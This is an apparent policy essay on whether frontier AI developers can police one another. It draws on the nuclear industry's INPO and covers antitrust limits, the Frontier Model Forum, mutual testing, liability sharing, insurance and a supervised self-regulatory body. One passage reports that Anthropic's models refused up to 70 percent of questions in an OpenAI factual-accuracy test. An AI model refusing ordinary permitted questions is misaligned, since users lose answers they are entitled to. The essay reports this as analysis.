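A utility that closed a reactor for repairs in 1979 lost money but kept its customers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that if an AI developer spends longer on safety, it releases its model later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors who pay for the computers it needs to build its next model. Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

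This race gives developers a reason to cooperate that the utilities did not have. Suppose two more months of testing would cut a developer's chance of a $30 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $300 million to it. If it waits alone, it loses $600 million in profit, of which $500 million goes to competitors. If all five developers wait, none loses customers to another, and each loses only $100 million. The extra testing is then worthwhile for each of them, even if an accident at one would not harm the others.

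Each developer would still do best by releasing its model while the others waited, so the agreement would need someone to check that they had all complied. Anthropic has acknowledged this need for verification. According to Lawfare, the company wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". That promise commits the company to little until somebody finds a way to verify a pause.

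Customers might see such an agreement differently, because they would wait longer for better products while the developers faced less competition. A safety agreement between competitors can resemble a cartel or actually be one.

### Secret methods and fast change

INPO could send a working engineer from one utility into another's control room because the visit exposed no trade secrets. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn how a competitor trains its models. Thomas notes that the details an inspector would most need, such as training data and the results of safety tests, are either trade secrets or things only insiders know. INPO's criticism was hard to dismiss because its inspectors came from other utilities, but AI developers would be reluctant to admit inspectors from their competitors.

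AI also changes quickly. Thomas estimates that rules written for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, released less than three years later. INPO visited each plant every two years and found the same reactor each time. Inspections of an AI developer every two years could miss an entire generation of models. Inspectors would have to follow the company's work almost continuously, which would expose more of its secrets.

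### A second opinion on dangerous releases

Even without competitive pressure, the unilateralist's curse could lead well-meaning developers to release a dangerous system. In the earlier example, each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of misjudgement, so the chance that at least one would release a dangerous system was about 10 percent.

A developer that underestimates the danger of its system will also underestimate how much the system might harm its rivals, so fear of a shared loss does little to correct the mistake.

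A second opinion would help a great deal. Suppose a developer could release a system only if one rival had also examined it and judged it safe. If the rival would independently make the same mistake 2 percent of the time, the chance of a dangerous release somewhere in the industry falls from about 10 percent to

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.2 percent

If the rival used similar tests and therefore missed half of the mistakes, the chance would be about 5 percent. That is still a large improvement, but its size depends heavily on how independent the reviewer is.

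A rival with a veto would also block some safe systems, sometimes by honest mistake. It would have a commercial motive to find fault, since delay might bring it customers. Utilities seldom had this problem, because one company's closed reactor brought the others little business.

### What antitrust law allows

Agreements between competitors can violate American antitrust law. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), a researcher at an AI company who finds a weakness that probably affects a competitor's model cannot simply call a counterpart there, because company lawyers would have to approve the call and the law is too unclear for them to do so quickly. The government can advise on a planned collaboration, but often takes months to answer. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines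 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

The legal risk depends on what the developers want to do. Sharing a warning about a security flaw is probably lawful already. Agreeing to hold back new models is riskier, because a court might treat it as a restriction of output, which can be illegal whatever its purpose. Jointly refusing to do business with a careless developer is the riskiest of the three. It would be an obvious target for a lawsuit, even though penalties of this kind are what self-policing needs most.

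Developers may also use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate on safety. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Evan Miller, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies on antitrust, argued that developers had more room to cooperate than the debate suggested (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

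Yet AI companies did ask Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lehane's remark is compatible with the request if the companies think they can lawfully exchange safety information but can't lawfully agree on a slowdown. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

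A narrower bill has support from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let developers share information and help one another with specified dangers, including AI that its owners can no longer monitor or shut down. They could also agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. Anyone relying on the exemption would have to prove good faith, and the department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that seemed likely to increase the danger.

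The bill would help AI developers cooperate more than it would help them police one another. Its exemption for sharing information expressly does not permit boycotts. Its provision on delays protects companies that agree to wait, but gives them no power over a company that refuses. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-September, though, any AI legislation had only a slim chance of passing before 2027.

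The utilities built INPO under much the same antitrust laws, without boycotting anyone. Insurers and the NRC imposed the serious penalties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. An AI industry body could also lawfully report a careless member to the government, but no American agency can yet withdraw a developer's licence.

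### What favours policing

In some ways, the AI industry is better suited to self-policing than nuclear power was. There are so few leading developers that their chief executives can talk without an annual meeting, and the others would notice if one stayed away. Each developer also has far more money at stake than a typical utility did.

A developer can also test much of a competitor's work without visiting it. Anyone can pay for access to a public model and try to make it misbehave, whereas no utility could operate another company's reactor remotely. But outside testing is possible only once a model is on sale, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during the developers' internal tests, which a paying customer would not have seen.

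Staff also move between the companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had previously worked at OpenAI. Someone who has worked at both can compare their safety practices, much as INPO's borrowed engineers could compare plants. Former employees usually have to keep their old employer's secrets, so the comparison often stays private. But they bring their standards to their new jobs, and a developer known for carelessness may find it harder to hire good researchers. That penalty should not raise antitrust objections, because each researcher decides separately where to work.

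### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which American AI developers cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. SpaceX's AI division is not a member, and neither are any start-ups or smaller companies.

The Forum has organised several exchanges of information about safety and security, much as INPO collects reports of mishaps. But it does not inspect or grade its members, and it has no equivalent of INPO's chief executives' meeting. Thomas considers it the beginnings of a self-regulatory body, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says it has "a very long way to go" before it matches INPO.

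The Forum's work on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, shows how limited the cooperation has been. American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on an industrial scale, using deception to get access. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12 to 18 months to between four and six. Evidence of an attack is scattered among several companies, so they would detect more if they pooled it.

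This should be an easy case for cooperation. Every American developer bears the loss, none of them gains customers from it, and nobody has to accuse a fellow member of carelessness. Yet Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's article attributes the silence mainly to antitrust law, but acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may contribute. Its writers had helped develop the bill it recommends, so they had some reason to stress the legal obstacle.

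### Testing and criticising competitors

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the Forum. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions but got more wrong.

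The exchange shows that direct competitors can examine each other's work and publish unflattering results, whereas INPO has never published its grades. But the two companies tested only models that were already released, so neither could have stopped the other from releasing a dangerous one. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may deter companies from testing unreleased models together. Protecting trade secrets is an equally good reason not to. Neither company had to fix the problems the other found, while a nuclear plant must tell INPO how it will deal with each problem.

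Criticism of competitors has mostly come from individual employees. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, irresponsible and reckless for releasing its Grok 4 model without a report on safety testing. xAI published a report the following month. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, though xAI could have been planning to publish anyway.

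No AI developer is publicly known to have penalised another for carelessness. In the closest case, which was commercial, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. It promised to keep allowing access for safety tests. A developer can thus punish a competitor without help from others when its own business is at stake, but losing access to a competitor's model would rarely deter a company that builds its own models.

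### After the break-ins

Cooperation increased after the incidents of 2026. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman in supporting Amodei's call for slower development. On 15 September OpenAI said that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

The three companies are planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's July proposal. He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards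 Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create would set standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce those standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The planners had also not decided whether it would run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government agency that already tests some models.

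The timing is like INPO's. The utilities began planning a joint organisation within weeks of Three Mile Island, and these three developers were working together within two months of the attack on Hugging Face. But it is hard to credit shared fate alone for their cooperation, because the government was also involved. The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

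Companies outside the group distrust the plan. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors choosing them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first evaluations but might have to meet the standards later. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes create one in response to public worry.

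A body without powers could still grow stronger, as INPO did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Gunningham and Rees's argument that the utilities kept taking self-regulation seriously because they always feared stricter government rules. AI developers have had less reason to fear such rules. In the week OpenAI confirmed the talks, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a hoax, and the accord he signed with developers two weeks later is voluntary.

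### Strengthening voluntary bodies

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, think that voluntary bodies can do important work because the companies have the expertise and money that safety requires. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They use these lessons to make five recommendations for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium set up by the American government, and two for national regulators. They aim to make AI safer without overburdening companies.

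Aviation and nuclear power are difficult to compare with AI because both have regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a plant. Companies in those industries need a licence to operate, and voluntary measures add to its requirements. The chemical industry's early experience with Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary scheme with little enforcement may improve an industry's image more than its conduct.

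### Making developers pay for one another

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that frontier developers share what he calls residual liability. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. For example, if the damage came to $100 billion and the company at fault could pay $60 billion, the other four would owe $10 billion each. That would turn each rival's $2 billion gain in the first row of the table above into an $8 billion loss, so any one of them would find it worthwhile to pay for policing.

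Shared liability thus directly addresses the diversion gain, which is the greatest weakness in AI developers' incentives. But developers would owe nothing until after a disaster, as with the retrospective premium under the Price-Anderson Act. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is impossible could therefore ignore a charge of $10 billion, even though it is harder to ignore than $5 million per reactor.

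Thomas objects that developers would negotiate safety rules with one another in private, without public input. He also worries that they would take less care if others shared the bill. That worry is weaker if the others pay only after the company at fault has lost everything it owns. A more practical problem is that a developer could owe billions for a rival's conduct without any right to inspect that rival. The liability would give developers a reason to police one another, but they could not do so unless the law also gave them that right.

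### Threatening a shared benefit

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a scheme that would give AI developers a shared fate through a benefit they could all lose. Developers could join a government-certified private body, and in return the courts would not hold them liable when users misused their models. They would remain liable for other harms and still have to obey ordinary legislation. According to Thomas, the whole body could lose its certificate after a serious lapse by one member, and all members would then lose their protection from liability.

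Under this arrangement, a developer would suffer a definite loss if a fellow member was careless, possibly before any catastrophe had happened. Developers could also choose which body to join, so careful ones would have a reason to keep careless ones out. Thomas objects that the framework allows small bodies for specialised uses of AI. A body with only two or three members can exert little peer pressure, and a careless company might find one that suited it. The protection is also controversial. OpenAI's own plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says the law should not give developers blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm.

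### A compulsory mutual insurer

Cristian Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer they set up for themselves. The mutual could inspect its members, set conditions for cover and charge careless members more. It could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, because competitors would get much of the benefit.

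Unlike shared liability, insurance costs a developer money every year. If the industry had a 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, expected claims would be $200 million a year. The mutual might collect $25 million from each of four careful developers and $100 million from a fifth that was careless. The careless developer would have an immediate reason to improve, even if its executives were sure that nothing would go wrong.

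A mutual could also ease the unilateralist's curse. Members would elect its board, so competitors would have an indirect vote on what each of them could safely do. Trout argues that a legal mandate would protect members from antitrust claims while they set safety standards together. American reactors already had liability insurance from an ordinary commercial insurer before Three Mile Island, which he takes as a sign that a mutual is better at getting companies to act together. He concedes that nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without the earlier insurance.

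The main objection is that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that insurers can estimate familiar dangers but struggle with ones that nobody has thought of. If the mutual charged too little, developers would feel safer than they were. Thomas adds that insurers failed for decades to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, because companies kept their data secret and the data soon went out of date. Insurers eventually made progress by requiring simple precautions, such as prompt software updates. Such requirements may stop the worst practices, but developers would not learn from them how to control a new and more capable model.

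### A self-regulatory body under federal supervision

Thomas proposes that Congress require every large developer to join a single self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organisation, and a new federal agency would supervise it. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Members would fund the staff, so the organisation could offer higher salaries than the government can.

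The organisation would write rules on matters such as testing before release, subject to the agency's approval. Small changes could take effect at once, but the agency would have a limited time to reverse them. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. A developer that skipped them could be fined or have the model suspended, and the worst offenders could lose the right to operate.

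FINRA works in this way under the Securities and Exchange Commission, with more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion. The firms compete fiercely, but they can agree on standards without breaking antitrust law because Congress set up the system. In an AI version, the law would satisfy the earlier conditions on visibility and pressure. It would also ease the race among developers, since none could gain by skipping a test that the others had to run. Developers would have to take part even if they expected no loss from a rival's accident.

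Critics usually say that the industry captures such bodies. An AI organisation might have a dozen members, each with great political influence, who could write rules to suit themselves or keep out newcomers. Thomas thinks independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an assertive agency would limit this. He also argues that compliance would add little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs, so the rules would be only a small barrier to new competitors. Gomez's complaint suggests that smaller developers would need convincing of this.

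The large developers may not want a body with so much power either. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but it did not want the agency to be able to block them. Under its plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to keep up. OpenAI wrote the plan before the attack on Hugging Face and has since helped design the new standards authority. The authority could adopt many of the rules Thomas wants without waiting for Congress, but it could not apply them to a developer that refused to join.
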